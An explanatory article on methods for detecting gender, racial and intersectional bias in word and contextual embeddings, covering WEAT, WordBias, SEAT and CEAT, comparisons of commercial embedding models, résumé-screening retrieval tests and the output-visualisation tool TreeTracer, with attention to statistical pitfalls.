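A score of 0.08 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even random vectors rarely sit at exactly 90 degrees to a chosen direction. In d dimensions, the average absolute cosine between a random vector and a fixed direction is about √(2/(πd)). With 300 dimensions, this average is 0.046, so 0.08 is less than twice what a random vector would score on average. With 50 dimensions, the average is 0.11.

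Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, found the same problem in trained embeddings. They trained skip-gram several times on the same sample of 23,000 Wikipedia articles, changing the number of dimensions. DirectBias fell towards zero as the number of dimensions increased. The number of dimensions often affected the score more than the choice of corpus did, and in one comparison it changed whether Twitter or Wikipedia appeared more biased. A team that picked the embedding with the lowest DirectBias might just be picking the one with the most dimensions.

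The order of the occupations was more reliable. It was similar across embedding sizes of 128 dimensions or more. Mirzaev and colleagues suggest comparing corpora only when the training settings match, and reporting how much the score varies with the choice of words.

A baseline is also useful for axes other than gender. Responsibly's example builds a race axis from 18 first names common among white Americans and 18 common among Black Americans. DirectBias for neutral occupations on this axis is 0.057, not far above the 0.046 expected from noise. The axis's word pairs include "central bank" with "Federal Reserve" and "Everton" with "Merseyside", which have no obvious connection with race. Building an axis from two lists of names doesn't guarantee that it measures race.

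### Associations between neutral words

Gender can also affect the similarity of two words when neither refers to gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues drew an axis from "football" to "softball" and found that the occupations furthest towards softball included bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Receptionists have no particular connection with softball, but both words are associated with women.

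To measure how much of a similarity comes from gender, they removed each vector's component along the gender direction and compared the words again. If w′ and v′ are the vectors without that component, and all the original vectors have length 1, the gender share is

β(w, v) = (w · v − cos(w′, v′)) / (w · v).

For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67%, so most of their similarity came from gender. For "pitcher" and "softball", it was −1%, which makes sense because pitchers play softball. In the invented example, "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.973 with gender and 0.977 without it, so β is about −0.5%. Gender doesn't explain their similarity, even though both words lean female.

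Responsibly's rerun also gave 67% for "receptionist", but only 17% for "businessman" and "football", compared with 31% in the paper. The exact percentages for individual words are therefore less reliable than the broad contrast between "receptionist" and "pitcher".

### The Word Embedding Association Test

An axis gives each word a score but does not show whether a difference between two sets of words could be due to chance. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) designed the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to check this. They based it on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair concepts. Most people are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than the other way round. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction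 time.

The user supplies four sets of words. X and Y are the targets, such as flowers and insects, and A and B are the attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The calculation has three parts:

1. **Score each target word.** s(w, A, B) is the word's average cosine similarity with the words in A, minus its average similarity with those in B.
2. **Compare the two target sets.** The test statistic is the sum of s over X minus the sum of s over Y. The effect size is d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words).
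3. **Check against chance.** The program mixes the target words together and divides them into two equal sets in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a larger test statistic than the real one.

We can try this on the invented vectors by adding a fourth occupation, "mechanic", at (0.36, 0.48, −0.8). Let X be nurse and receptionist, Y be engineer and mechanic, A be "she" and B be "he". The four scores are 0.768, 0.576, −0.768 and −0.576. The two means differ by 1.344 and the standard deviation is 0.679, so d is 1.98, almost the maximum of 2. This very large effect is still weak evidence, because there are only six ways to divide four words into two labelled pairs, and the real division would score highest by chance one time in six. With eight words on each side there are 12,870 divisions, which allows a much more demanding test.

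Caliskan and her co-authors applied WEAT to GloVe vectors from 840 billion words of web text, using word lists from published psychology studies. They reproduced every human association they tried. One test used names from an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. In the GloVe embedding, those names were also closer to pleasant words than the African American names were. In a related test, the gender associations of 50 occupations had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women working in them.

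Packer, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters*, applied WEAT to five embeddings at Google: word2vec, GloVe, two smaller models with 50 and 128 dimensions, and the Universal Sentence Encoder, which produces vectors for whole sentences. All five had learned the expected associations for flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons, but only some matched common human biases about groups of people.

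The table compares effect sizes for three of these embeddings. The GloVe and human figures come from Caliskan and colleagues, the word2vec figures from Responsibly, and the sentence encoder figures from *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018).

| Targets and attributes | People | GloVe | word2vec | Sentence encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.38 |
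| Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| European/African American names, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Male/female names, career/family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 0.02 |
| Maths/arts, male/female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Science/arts, male/female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.24 |
| Young/old people's names, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.37 | 1.01 |

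The columns for embeddings are better compared with each other than with the human column, since the "subjects" in WEAT are words, not people. Small differences between embeddings mean little. When Responsibly reran the tests on GloVe, most of its figures were up to 5% higher than the published ones. The gaps are consistent with one program dividing by n and the other by n − 1 when calculating the standard deviation.

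The career and family association almost disappears in the sentence encoder, and word2vec lacks the preference for young people's names that GloVe shows. Cer and colleagues attribute the encoder's weaker social associations to its training data and mixture of training tasks. But the encoder still shows racial associations. With the names from the résumé experiment, d was −0.37 for one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 0.72 for another.

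### What a WEAT score leaves out

The effect size measures how cleanly two sets of words separate, however small the gap between them. It reaches its maximum of 2 when every word in X has one score and every word in Y has another. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, show that when each set contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2. They compared "door" with "curtain", using "masculine" and "feminine" as attributes. The difference in similarity was only 0.021, but WEAT gave "door" the strongest possible male association. Using "man" and "woman" instead reversed the result. A report of a WEAT result should therefore include the raw difference and the number of words in each set.

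Word frequency can also distort the score. In word2vec and GloVe, the length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is, and cosine similarity divides by that length. Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 1 and a dot product of 1 with both the "male" and "female" attribute vectors, which have lengths 2 and 2.5. The cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so the neutral word appears to lean male. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the problem is usually small for gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common, but it could be worse for pleasant and unpleasant words. Their alternative, the relational inner product association, takes the dot product of the word's vector and the group direction without first scaling the word's vector to length 1.

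Different patterns can also produce the same score. A high score for male and female names might mean that male names are close to career words, that female names are close to family words, or that female names are unusually far from career words. These patterns need different responses, so it helps to examine the four average similarities separately.

A high effect size can also be statistically insignificant. Responsibly compared words such as "citizen" with words such as "immigrant" and found that the citizen words were more pleasant (d = 0.70, p = 0.14). The example describes this result as no bias, but "inconclusive" would be more accurate because only six words were left on each side.

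Packer and colleagues also warn that a low score can be misleading. A developer could train a model to remove negative associations from the 50 names in a test, and the model would then score low while keeping the same associations for every other name.

### Several groups at once

Testing one pair of groups at a time can miss stereotypes about people who belong to several groups, such as Black women or poor young men. WordBias is an interactive tool for finding associations with these intersectional groups in static embeddings. Ghai, Hoque and Mueller (2021) built it partly because the Projector does not calculate bias scores and can show only two kinds of bias in one view. They also state that the Projector allows only one word per group, although the Projector's own paper describes averaging all the words that match a search.

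WordBias represents each group by the average vector of its seed words. There are about 20 for each gender, including "he", "son", "uncle" and "nephews" for men. A word's score is then a difference between two cosine distances, where cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity:

score(w) = distance(w, g₁) − distance(w, g₂).

A positive score means that the word is closer to the second group. If the first group is "he" and the second is "she", the invented vector for "nurse" is 1.024 from "he" and 0.256 from "she". Its score is the difference, 0.768 towards "she", which is the same as its skew.

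The screen shows one vertical axis for each pair of groups. The five default pairs are male and female, Black and White, Muslim and Christian, young and old, and rich and poor. Each word appears as a line that crosses each axis at the height of its score there. Pointing at "nuns" highlights a line that passes near the female, Christian, White, old and poor ends. The user can also display a ready-made set of words that ought to be neutral, such as professions or personality traits, or add a new axis by typing seed words for its two ends.

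To find words associated with an intersectional group, the user drags over one end of several axes, and the tool lists the words whose lines pass through all the selected parts. Ghai and colleagues tried this on the 50,000 most frequent lower-case words in the Google News embedding, taking the top quarter of words on each selected side. These are some of the words they reported:

| Groups selected | Examples of words returned |
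|---|---|
| Black, Muslim, male | gun, assassination, thugs, looter, dictators, lynch |
| Rich, old, White | attractive, desirable, castle, golfing, aristocratic |
| Young, Christian, male | career, brilliant, heroes, fearless, mastery |
| Poor, female | eviction, witchcraft, prostitution, homelessness, uninsured |

The contrast between the first and third rows is disturbing, but the scores don't distinguish between violence against a group and violence by it. "Lynch" is probably there because of violence against Black people, while "thugs" suggests violence by them. A word can also be selected because it appears in separate articles about Black people, Muslims and men, even if no text is about Black Muslim men.

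Some words will pass any such selection by chance. If half the words fall on each side of an axis, the top quarter of one side is an eighth of the vocabulary. With three unrelated axes, about 1 word in 512 would pass all three tests, or nearly 100 of the 50,000. Evidence of bias therefore has to come from how strong the scores are and whether the words share a theme, not merely from getting a list back. The published lists contain only examples that the designers found striking.

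The method also misses associations that apply only to a combination of groups. Ghai and colleagues give the example of hair weaves, which people associate with Black women but not strongly with Black people or women in general.

### Why WordBias draws lines instead of a map

A map made with t-SNE or a similar method could also display words with many scores. The WordBias paper rejects this option because dimensionality reduction almost always loses information, so it could make a word look more or less biased than it is, which the paper considers unacceptable for such a sensitive subject. It also rules out scatter plots, which become unreadable beyond a few dimensions, and radar charts, which can show only a few words before the shapes overlap.

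WordBias still reduces 300 numbers to five, but the user knows what each of the five represents and can read a word's score on one axis without distortion from the others.

WordBias can also exaggerate scores when it ranks them by percentile. It offers this option because raw scores are hard to compare across axes, since 0.3 might be extreme for gender and ordinary for race. Percentile ranking replaces a score with the share of words on the same side of the axis that score no higher. If 900 of the 1,000 words on one side score 0.01 or less, a word at exactly 0.01 appears at 0.9, near the end of the axis, although it is almost neutral. The other option, min-max scaling, stretches the raw scores to run from −1 to 1 and keeps their relative sizes. Ghai and colleagues recommend checking both versions and the raw scores.

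An axis with two ends also scores every word as leaning towards one of them. WordBias reports that "asian" leans White, because the race axis has only Black and White ends. If a word had a similarity of 0.25 with the White seed words and 0.20 with the Black ones, it would lean White by 0.05, even if it were far closer to a third group that the tool never measured. The same would apply to "Buddhist" on an axis from Islam to Christianity. An axis can compare only the groups at its ends, so a user interested in Asian people needs to add an axis with suitable seed words.

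### Searching without naming the groups

All these methods depend on someone thinking of the right groups. An American team might never test for caste discrimination, and so overlook associations with certain Indian surnames. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, developed an algorithm that finds the groups itself, starting from a list of names:

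1. It removes names with other common meanings, such as "May" and "Virginia".
2. It sorts the remaining names into 12 clusters with similar vectors. These tend to reflect gender, religion and other social divisions, although nobody has labelled them.
3. It sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food or occupations.
4. For each cluster of names, it picks the three words in each category that are most strongly associated with that cluster compared with the others.
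5. It checks whether each association is stronger than chance would produce.

The last step matters because a search for the strongest associations will always find some. To estimate what chance would produce, the program rotates all the name vectors together in a random direction. This keeps the distances between names the same but removes any real relationship with the words. The program then picks the best words again and records their score. It repeats the whole process 10,000 times, and an association counts only if few of these random searches score as high.

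Testing all 12 × 64 = 768 combinations at a 5% threshold would produce about 38 false findings even if the embedding had no real associations. The algorithm applies a stricter threshold, which limits false findings to about 5% of the associations it reports.

The algorithm linked one cluster of American first names in the Google News embedding with "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported", and another with "aggravated robbery". In a GloVe embedding, it linked one cluster with "turban", "saree" and "hijab", and another with "cartel" and "undocumented". Crowd workers judged the associations largely consistent with human stereotypes.

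Swinger and colleagues suggest that finding few or no associations could be a useful sign that an embedding is safe to use, but this holds only for groups that can be identified from names. First names often indicate gender, religion or ethnic background, but they rarely indicate whether someone is disabled, so the algorithm could miss stereotypes about disabled people. To check for those, a practitioner would still need to choose seed words and build an axis.

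## Inspecting models whose vectors depend on the sentence

The lists, axes and tests described so far rely on each word having one fixed vector. Most current systems instead produce contextual embeddings, using neural networks called transformers. BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, is a widely studied example. It processes a text roughly like this:

1. It splits the text into words and pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. "Nurse" starts with the same numbers in every sentence.
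2. A layer of the network adjusts each vector using the other vectors in the text, so a nearby "he" or "hospital" can change the vector for "nurse".
3. Further layers repeat the adjustment. A common size of BERT has 12 layers.

In a model with 12 layers, a thousand sentences that each contain "nurse" once produce 12,000 vectors for the word, one for each sentence and layer. A single dot labelled "nurse" on a plot could represent any of these vectors or an average of them.

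Commercial embedding models usually return one vector for a whole passage, for example by averaging the vectors of its words. To get a vector for "nurse" alone, the user has to submit that word as the entire passage. Whether a model returns a vector for each word or for the whole passage, the person inspecting it has to choose which sentences to use, and this choice can change the result.

### Template sentences

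One option is to put each word into sentences that add almost no meaning, such as "This is Katie." May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, used such templates to extend WEAT from words to sentences. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) does the same calculation on sentence vectors. These are the effect sizes for four of the seven models they tested:

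| Targets and attributes, in template sentences | Averaged GloVe vectors | Universal Sentence Encoder | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.56 | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European/African American names, pleasant/unpleasant | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male/female names, career/family | 1.74 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

SEAT found almost no racial or gender bias in BERT. May and colleagues warn against concluding that BERT is unbiased, because the test can detect a bias but cannot show that a model has none.

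Scores also depend heavily on the wording of the test. The Universal Sentence Encoder's score for careers and family was near zero for single words but 0.83 in template sentences. BERT's score for the stereotype that women are less competent than men was −0.81 for single words, 0.39 in neutral templates and 1.17 in sentences that described the person as an engineer. Similar tests also gave different results. In template sentences, BERT's association of maths and the arts with gender was highly significant (p = 0.00001), while its association of science and the arts with gender was not (p = 0.14).

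May and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The templates may be less neutral than they look, or cosine similarity may be a poor measure of likeness for these models.

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but compared only the vectors of the words of interest, which reduces the influence of the rest of the sentence. Results still varied widely between models. In tests of intersectional groups, the share of significant stereotyped associations ranged from 10% for one version of GPT-2 to 71% for one version of BERT. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reports that SEAT results are erratic when the templates include more context. A single SEAT score is therefore weak evidence, and anyone using the test should try several templates and report how much the scores vary.

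### Averaging over many sentences

Another option is to use sentences that people really wrote. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Guo and Caliskan published in 2021, picks a random sentence for each word, calculates a WEAT effect size from those occurrences, and repeats this many times. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes how the test drew on 10,000 random sentences per word from Reddit comments. It then combines the effect sizes into a weighted average:

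combined effect size = Σ vᵢESᵢ / Σ vᵢ,

where ESᵢ is the effect size from one set of sentences. The weight vᵢ is 1 divided by the variance of that result, including the variation between sets, so noisier results count for less. Suppose one set gives an effect size of 1.0 with a variance of 0.1, and another gives 0.2 with a variance of 0.4. The weights are 10 and 2.5, and the combined effect size is (10 + 0.5) / 12.5 = 0.84.

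The average effect size hides whether a skew appears in nearly all contexts or only a few, which are different problems, so a histogram of the separate effect sizes is worth drawing as well. The source of the sentences also matters, since Reddit comments may use "nurse" differently from the medical records or job adverts that a product will handle.

Averaging does not solve every problem with these tests. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reviewed several of them, including SEAT and CEAT, and found the results inconsistent and sensitive to small implementation details.

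### First names as a bridge

BERT learned by filling in blanks, so its predictions can also reveal associations, with no need to compare vectors. It might give "she" a probability of 0.6 in "___ is a nurse" and 0.2 in the first blank of "___ is a ___". The log-probability score is the logarithm of their ratio, here log(0.6 / 0.2) = log 3, or about 1.1. Dividing by the second probability corrects for how common "she" is in general.

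Louis-Alexandre and Waldner (2023), in *Visual Exploration of Indirect Bias in Language Models*, adapted this score to find indirect bias, such as the link between "receptionist" and "softball" that comes from gender. Their tool, presented at a Eurographics conference, uses 779 first names that were popular in the United States between 1920 and 2020. To measure how strongly BERT associates hairdressers with women, it does the following:

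1. It calculates how much more likely each name becomes when the person is a hairdresser, using sentences such as "Hi! I'm called ___ and I'm a hairdresser."
2. It calculates how much more likely "woman" becomes after each name, using sentences such as "Aubrey is a ___."
3. It calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores. A high correlation means that the names BERT favours for hairdressers are also the ones it associates with women.

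The same method can link occupations with drinks, sports or any of 618 personal traits. Tea and milk were the drinks most strongly associated with women, and beer and liquor with men. Tea and milk also correlated with occupations such as nanny, and beer and liquor with mechanic, so gender could explain why BERT associates certain jobs with certain drinks.

The tool displays the scores in a table and a t-SNE scatterplot. In the table, the user picks an occupation, such as homemaker, to see the five traits that correlate most with it and the five that correlate least. In the scatterplot, each dot is an occupation or sport. Colouring the dots by their association with "female" shows whether gender might explain the groups.

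Ten volunteers tried the tool, five with the table and five with the scatterplot. The table was easier to understand at first, and scatterplot users made little use of the dots' positions. Both groups found it hard to judge whether a sensitive attribute explained an indirect association. They also questioned some results, such as a link between engineers and homosexuality. Louis-Alexandre and Waldner note that first names probably can't predict sexual orientation. A strong correlation in this tool therefore means little when names are only weakly connected to the attribute.

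### A woman plumber in Dutch

A contextual model could in principle correct a stereotype whenever the sentence contradicts it. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested this on a Dutch BERT model they trained from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words.

The researchers first needed a gender direction for vectors that change with the sentence. They took up to 200 occurrences of each word in a list of gendered pairs, such as "koning" (king) and "koningin" (queen), and trained a linear classifier to separate the male vectors from the female ones. The gender direction is perpendicular to the flat boundary that the classifier finds between the two groups. By about the twentieth pass through the training text, the classifier could sort words it had not seen with about 92% accuracy.

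Klein and colleagues then placed occupations in 5,148 sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber") and checked whether the vector for the occupation fell on the side matching the person's gender. It did so in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype and 43.7% of those that went against it.

Dutch has female forms for many occupations, such as "directrice" for a female "directeur". When a sentence about a woman in a stereotypically male job used the female form, the vector fell on the female side 83% of the time, compared with 9% for the unmarked form.

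The results for unmarked forms are clearest when rearranged to show how often the occupation's vector fell on the female side:

| Occupation | Sentence about a man | Sentence about a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 7% | 9% |
| Stereotypically female | 60% | 60% |

Changing the person from a man to a woman made almost no difference. The type of occupation made a large one.

This result may not apply to other models. Unmarked Dutch job titles were historically male, so the model may have learned a fact about Dutch grammar along with a stereotype, and a single direction cannot separate the two. The model was also tiny by current standards, and Klein and colleagues did not test whether it made mistakes in an application. But the result shows that a vector computed for each sentence doesn't necessarily reflect what the sentence states. A practitioner can repeat the test on another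 model by changing only the pronoun and measuring how far the occupation's vector moves.

### Gender in many directions

Klein and colleagues also looked for gender in the 768 numbers that make up each vector. The most informative one, number 211, was enough to classify words as male or female with 77% accuracy. Removing it barely affected the classifier that used all 768, which stayed above 92%. The model therefore has no single "gender number" to plot. Many of the numbers could be used to recognise male words, but fewer could be used to recognise female words. Klein and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model treats male as the default.

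This does not by itself prove that capturing gender takes more than one direction, because one direction can combine all 768 numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2020, arguing that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. If they are right, a plot of words along one gender axis can look balanced while a classifier can still recover gender from the rest of the vector. Training a classifier is therefore a useful check when a plot looks balanced.

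Comparing layers may also help to separate grammar from stereotypes. Earlier layers tend to capture grammar and word form, while later layers capture more of the meaning. Klein and colleagues used only the last layer, but suggest examining the others. A practitioner could learn a separate gender direction for each layer, then plot the position of "plumber" at every layer for "he is a plumber" and "she is a plumber". If the two lines separated and then rejoined, that would suggest that the model encodes the pronoun's gender but loses it before the last layer.

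### Nine embedding models and about 60 jobs

Businesses are more likely to use a ready-made text embedding model than to train BERT. Rakivnenko and colleagues compared nine such models in 2024, using about 60 occupations. They measured whether each model associated each occupation more with "woman" or "man", and more with "girl" or "boy".

| Model | Overall lean | Strongest female associations | Strongest male associations |
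|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 v1 | Mixed | nurse, nanny, housekeeper | captain, maestro, mechanic |
| Amazon Titan v1 | Mixed | secretary, hairdresser, nurse | maestro, manager, captain |
| BAAI bge-large-zh | Mixed | sheriff, hairdresser, nurse, cleaner | boss, CEO, manager |
| Cohere English v3 | Mixed | homemaker, nurse, housekeeper | captain, manager, skipper |
| Google BERT-large | Mostly male | broadcaster, interior designer, bookkeeper | protégé, mechanic, tailor |
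| Meta Llama 2 70B | All female | guidance counselor, construction worker, supervisor | none |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Mostly female | homemaker, socialite, nurse | manager |
| Voyage 01 | Mixed | socialite, secretary, nanny | mechanic, chief, skipper |
| msmarco-distilbert | Stronger on the female side | housekeeper, nurse | philosopher, janitor, magician |

The scores ranged from about −0.02 to 0.02 for Voyage, and from −0.2 to 0.5 for msmarco-distilbert. A model that gives all words similar vectors will show small differences on any subject, so a narrow range does not necessarily mean less bias. Comparing each difference with the model's usual spread of similarities would be fairer.

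The models' overall leans toward men or women are also hard to interpret. Llama 2 associated even "construction worker" with women, which suggests that "woman" and "girl" were closer than "man" and "boy" to most words in that model. The order of the occupations is therefore more informative than whether their scores are above or below zero. The BAAI model's result for "sheriff" may have a simpler explanation, since the "zh" in the model's name means it is the Chinese version, and the test words were English.

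The choice of gender words could reverse a result. Cohere's model associated "lawyer", "accountant" and "cleaner" more with "man" than "woman", but more with "girl" than "boy".

Zhukov, one of the study's four authors, describes them all as founders of IngestAI, a Silicon Valley start-up, in his announcement *IngestAI Founders Uncover Gender Bias in Popular Text Embedding Models*. None of the nine models is the company's own. He wrongly describes the paper as published in a "Stanford archive"; it appeared on a public preprint server that Stanford does not run.

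### 100,000 words in newer models

Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo (2025), in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, ran 100,000 common English words through five embedding models. They used a version of WEAT that scores one word at a time against eight female and eight male words. A strong association here means an effect size of at least 0.8.

| Model | Words leaning female | Strongly female words | Strongly male words |
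|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 63% | 20,174 | 6,629 |
| Cohere English v3 | 33% | 8,604 | 23,695 |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 29% | 9,275 | 34,546 |
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 14% | 2,895 | 26,358 |

This table leaves out the fifth model, BGE-M3, because the paper's chart shows 54% of the model's words leaning male, while the paper's results table shows 54% leaning female.

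The Microsoft figure of 86% may arise because one set of gender words is closer to words in general, as with Llama 2, since 86% of English words are unlikely to carry a male stereotype. The themes were more consistent across the models. Chuthamsatid and colleagues grouped the most strongly associated words into clusters, plotted them with t-SNE and had GPT-3.5 name them. Female clusters often concerned fashion, beauty, healthcare and sexual content, and male clusters concerned sports, technology and business.

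The race results need even more care. Between 81% and 95% of words leaned White rather than Black, but the word lists, which ChatGPT generated, consisted mostly of nationalities, such as "American" and "German" for White and "Congolese" and "Haitian" for Black. Many everyday words could be closer to "American" than to "Congolese" for reasons that have little to do with race.

Choosing a better-performing model may not reduce bias. *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (2024) found that models that ranked higher on a standard benchmark were more prone to bias, with a correlation of 0.77.

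### Changing one word in a passage

A model designed to embed passages can be tested for bias by comparing the vectors of two passages that differ only in a name or pronoun. This is more realistic than testing it on single words.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, swapped the names of people and countries in many film summaries to make 20 versions of each. If names had no effect, any two versions of the same summary would have a similarity of 1. The average similarity ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across 14 embedding models. Some of this difference is legitimate, because swapping a country can change what a story is about, but the effect remained when they swapped only people's names.

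In another example, Alejandro feeds an injured bird. For 13 of the 14 models, this story was closer to one in which Alejandro eats the bird than to one in which Jelani feeds it. The example exaggerates the effect of the name, because the two Alejandro stories also share the phrase "the injured bird", which is worded differently in the Jelani story.

Such differences can affect who appears first in a search engine's results. In *The Severe Gender & Racial Bias In Embedding Search*, the GDELT Project wrote "he" and "she" versions of six short passages about imaginary chief executives. It then ranked all twelve by similarity to the search term "ceo", using an unnamed commercial model.

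| Passage | "He" version | "She" version |
|---|---|---|
| A visionary turns a struggling start-up into an industry giant | 0.677 | 0.661 |
| An ambitious CEO in a lively city | 0.665 | 0.645 |
| A visionary with bold decisions and a compassionate heart | 0.661 | 0.643 |
| The tireless head of a tech giant | 0.650 | 0.627 |
| A choice between profit and sustainability | 0.640 | 0.630 |
| A CEO juggling ambition and compassion | 0.629 | 0.610 |

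The "he" version scored higher every time, by 0.010 to 0.023. These small gaps matter because the best and worst "he" passages are only 0.048 apart. If the search engine showed three results, all of them would be about men, as would four of the top five.

A t-SNE map of the twelve passages would probably hide this, because the two versions of each passage would appear next to each other. A chart would show it better, with one line per pair joining the two versions' similarities to the search term. If every line slopes the same way, the ranking depends on gender. Six pairs and one search term are too few to describe a whole model, so a team should repeat the test with its own documents and searches, including "nurse" as well as "ceo".

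In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. They added 120 different names to more than 500 real résumés and used three leading open embedding models to find the résumés most similar to each of more than 500 job descriptions. They checked whether the selected résumés were evenly divided between groups. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. Black men fared worst, with other groups preferred over them in up to 100% of tests.

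In these searches, résumés from the right occupation scored only 0.044 higher on average than résumés from other occupations. Shortening the résumés increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%, since the name then made up more of the text. Changing how Wilson and Caliskan matched names for frequency could also change which race the models favoured in most tests. Some of the names, such as "Hope" and "Ebony", are also ordinary words, which may affect the vectors for reasons unrelated to race.

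Deleting names and pronouns may not remove every gender cue from a text. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine embedding models on biographies and found that implicit gender cues remained after explicit ones were removed.

### Drawing the text a model writes

Chatbots produce text, so another option is to inspect the text itself. One answer shows little, because the model picks each word at random according to its probabilities and may write something different next time. TreeTracer, a tool from ETH Zurich that Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Unsaid*, released in June 2026, combines hundreds of answers into one picture:

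1. The user writes the start of a sentence, such as "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a", and chooses two lists of names.
2. The model continues the sentence several times for each name. The case studies used 15 names per list and 15 continuations per name, or 225 for each list.
3. The program groups continuations with the same grammatical structure and keeps the most common structures.
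4. A second language model sorts the important words into categories, such as caring professions.
5. The program merges continuations that begin with the same words in the same categories. The result is a tree whose branches are thicker where the model gave the words a higher probability.

A word may be missing from one tree only because the model happened not to pick it. The tool therefore uses the model to calculate the word's probability after every name in both lists. If "she" has an average probability of 0.70 in one set of sentences and 0.10 in the other, the first set's share is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) = 87.5%.

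For an 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, the shares for the sentence about a degree were:

| Next word | Female names | Male names |
|---|---|---|
| teacher | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| lawyer | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| doctor | 40.7% | 59.3% |
| professional | 31.4% | 68.6% |

The tree for female names also had a prominent branch for "nurse". In the tree for male names, the "professional" branch led to continuations such as "professional soccer player", although the word alone could suggest that the model associates men with more serious careers. Readers can easily check this by following the branch, which is an advantage over a score alone.

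A share can be high even when the model would almost never write the word. For example, probabilities of 0.0007 and 0.0001 would also give 87.5%. To set the height of each box in the tree, the program adds up a word's probability over all the continuations but divides by the number it kept, so the height can exceed 1 and is not a true probability. Some branches also rest on very few continuations. The "soccer player" branch has only two.

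Seven computer science students tried TreeTracer and gave it a usability score of 76.9 out of 100, compared with an industry average of 68. Pelossi and colleagues did not measure whether it helped the students find more biases than other tools would. The researchers acknowledge that the second language model may add its own biases when it sorts words, and that small changes in punctuation or phrasing can alter the results.

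A tree of continuations is easier to read than a map of vectors and closer to what users will see. It doesn't require dimensionality reduction or depend on whether cosine similarity is meaningful for a given model. But it covers only one sentence opening at a time, and it can't show associations that affect search rankings but never appear in generated text.

Tests of a model's vectors and tests of its outputs can find opposite biases. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening* found that embedding models mostly favoured White and male names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) asked thirteen language models for yes-or-no decisions on résumés. GPT-3.5 answered yes for men more often than for women, by 1.92 percentage points, but ten of the other twelve models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The two papers tested different models on different tasks, so their results don't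 contradict each other. A company that uses an embedding model to shortlist applicants and a chatbot to assess them would need to test both.

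## What a practitioner can and cannot learn by looking

Inspecting an embedding can make a practitioner aware of a skew before it reaches a product, but it can also mislead. The practitioner may never search for the group that matters, or may pick seed words that happen to reverse the result. Some methods produce striking examples almost regardless of the embedding. Even a real skew may not affect the product, and an embedding may still do harm when it looks unbiased.

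### People find what they search for

An axis or a search box reveals only the associations that someone thinks to test, and people tend to test for biases they have heard of. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems, published over ten years at four leading research venues. Many of the papers covered more than one aspect of identity:

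| Aspect of identity | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 151 | 80% |
| Race or ethnicity | 57 | 30% |
| Age | 39 | 21% |
| Religion | 36 | 19% |
| Nationality | 25 | 13% |

Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 considered only men and women. Researchers often said they chose gender because labelled data was easy to get. Only a few papers dealt with caste, people who stutter, or lesser-known dialects of Arabic and German.

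The review covers researchers, not people who use visualisation tools, and for two of the four venues it screened only the first 250 search results. But the tools get their word lists from this research. WordBias, for example, takes its seed words from earlier papers, and four of its five default axes match topics in the table. It has no default axis for caste, so a user worried about caste sees nothing relevant until they add one.

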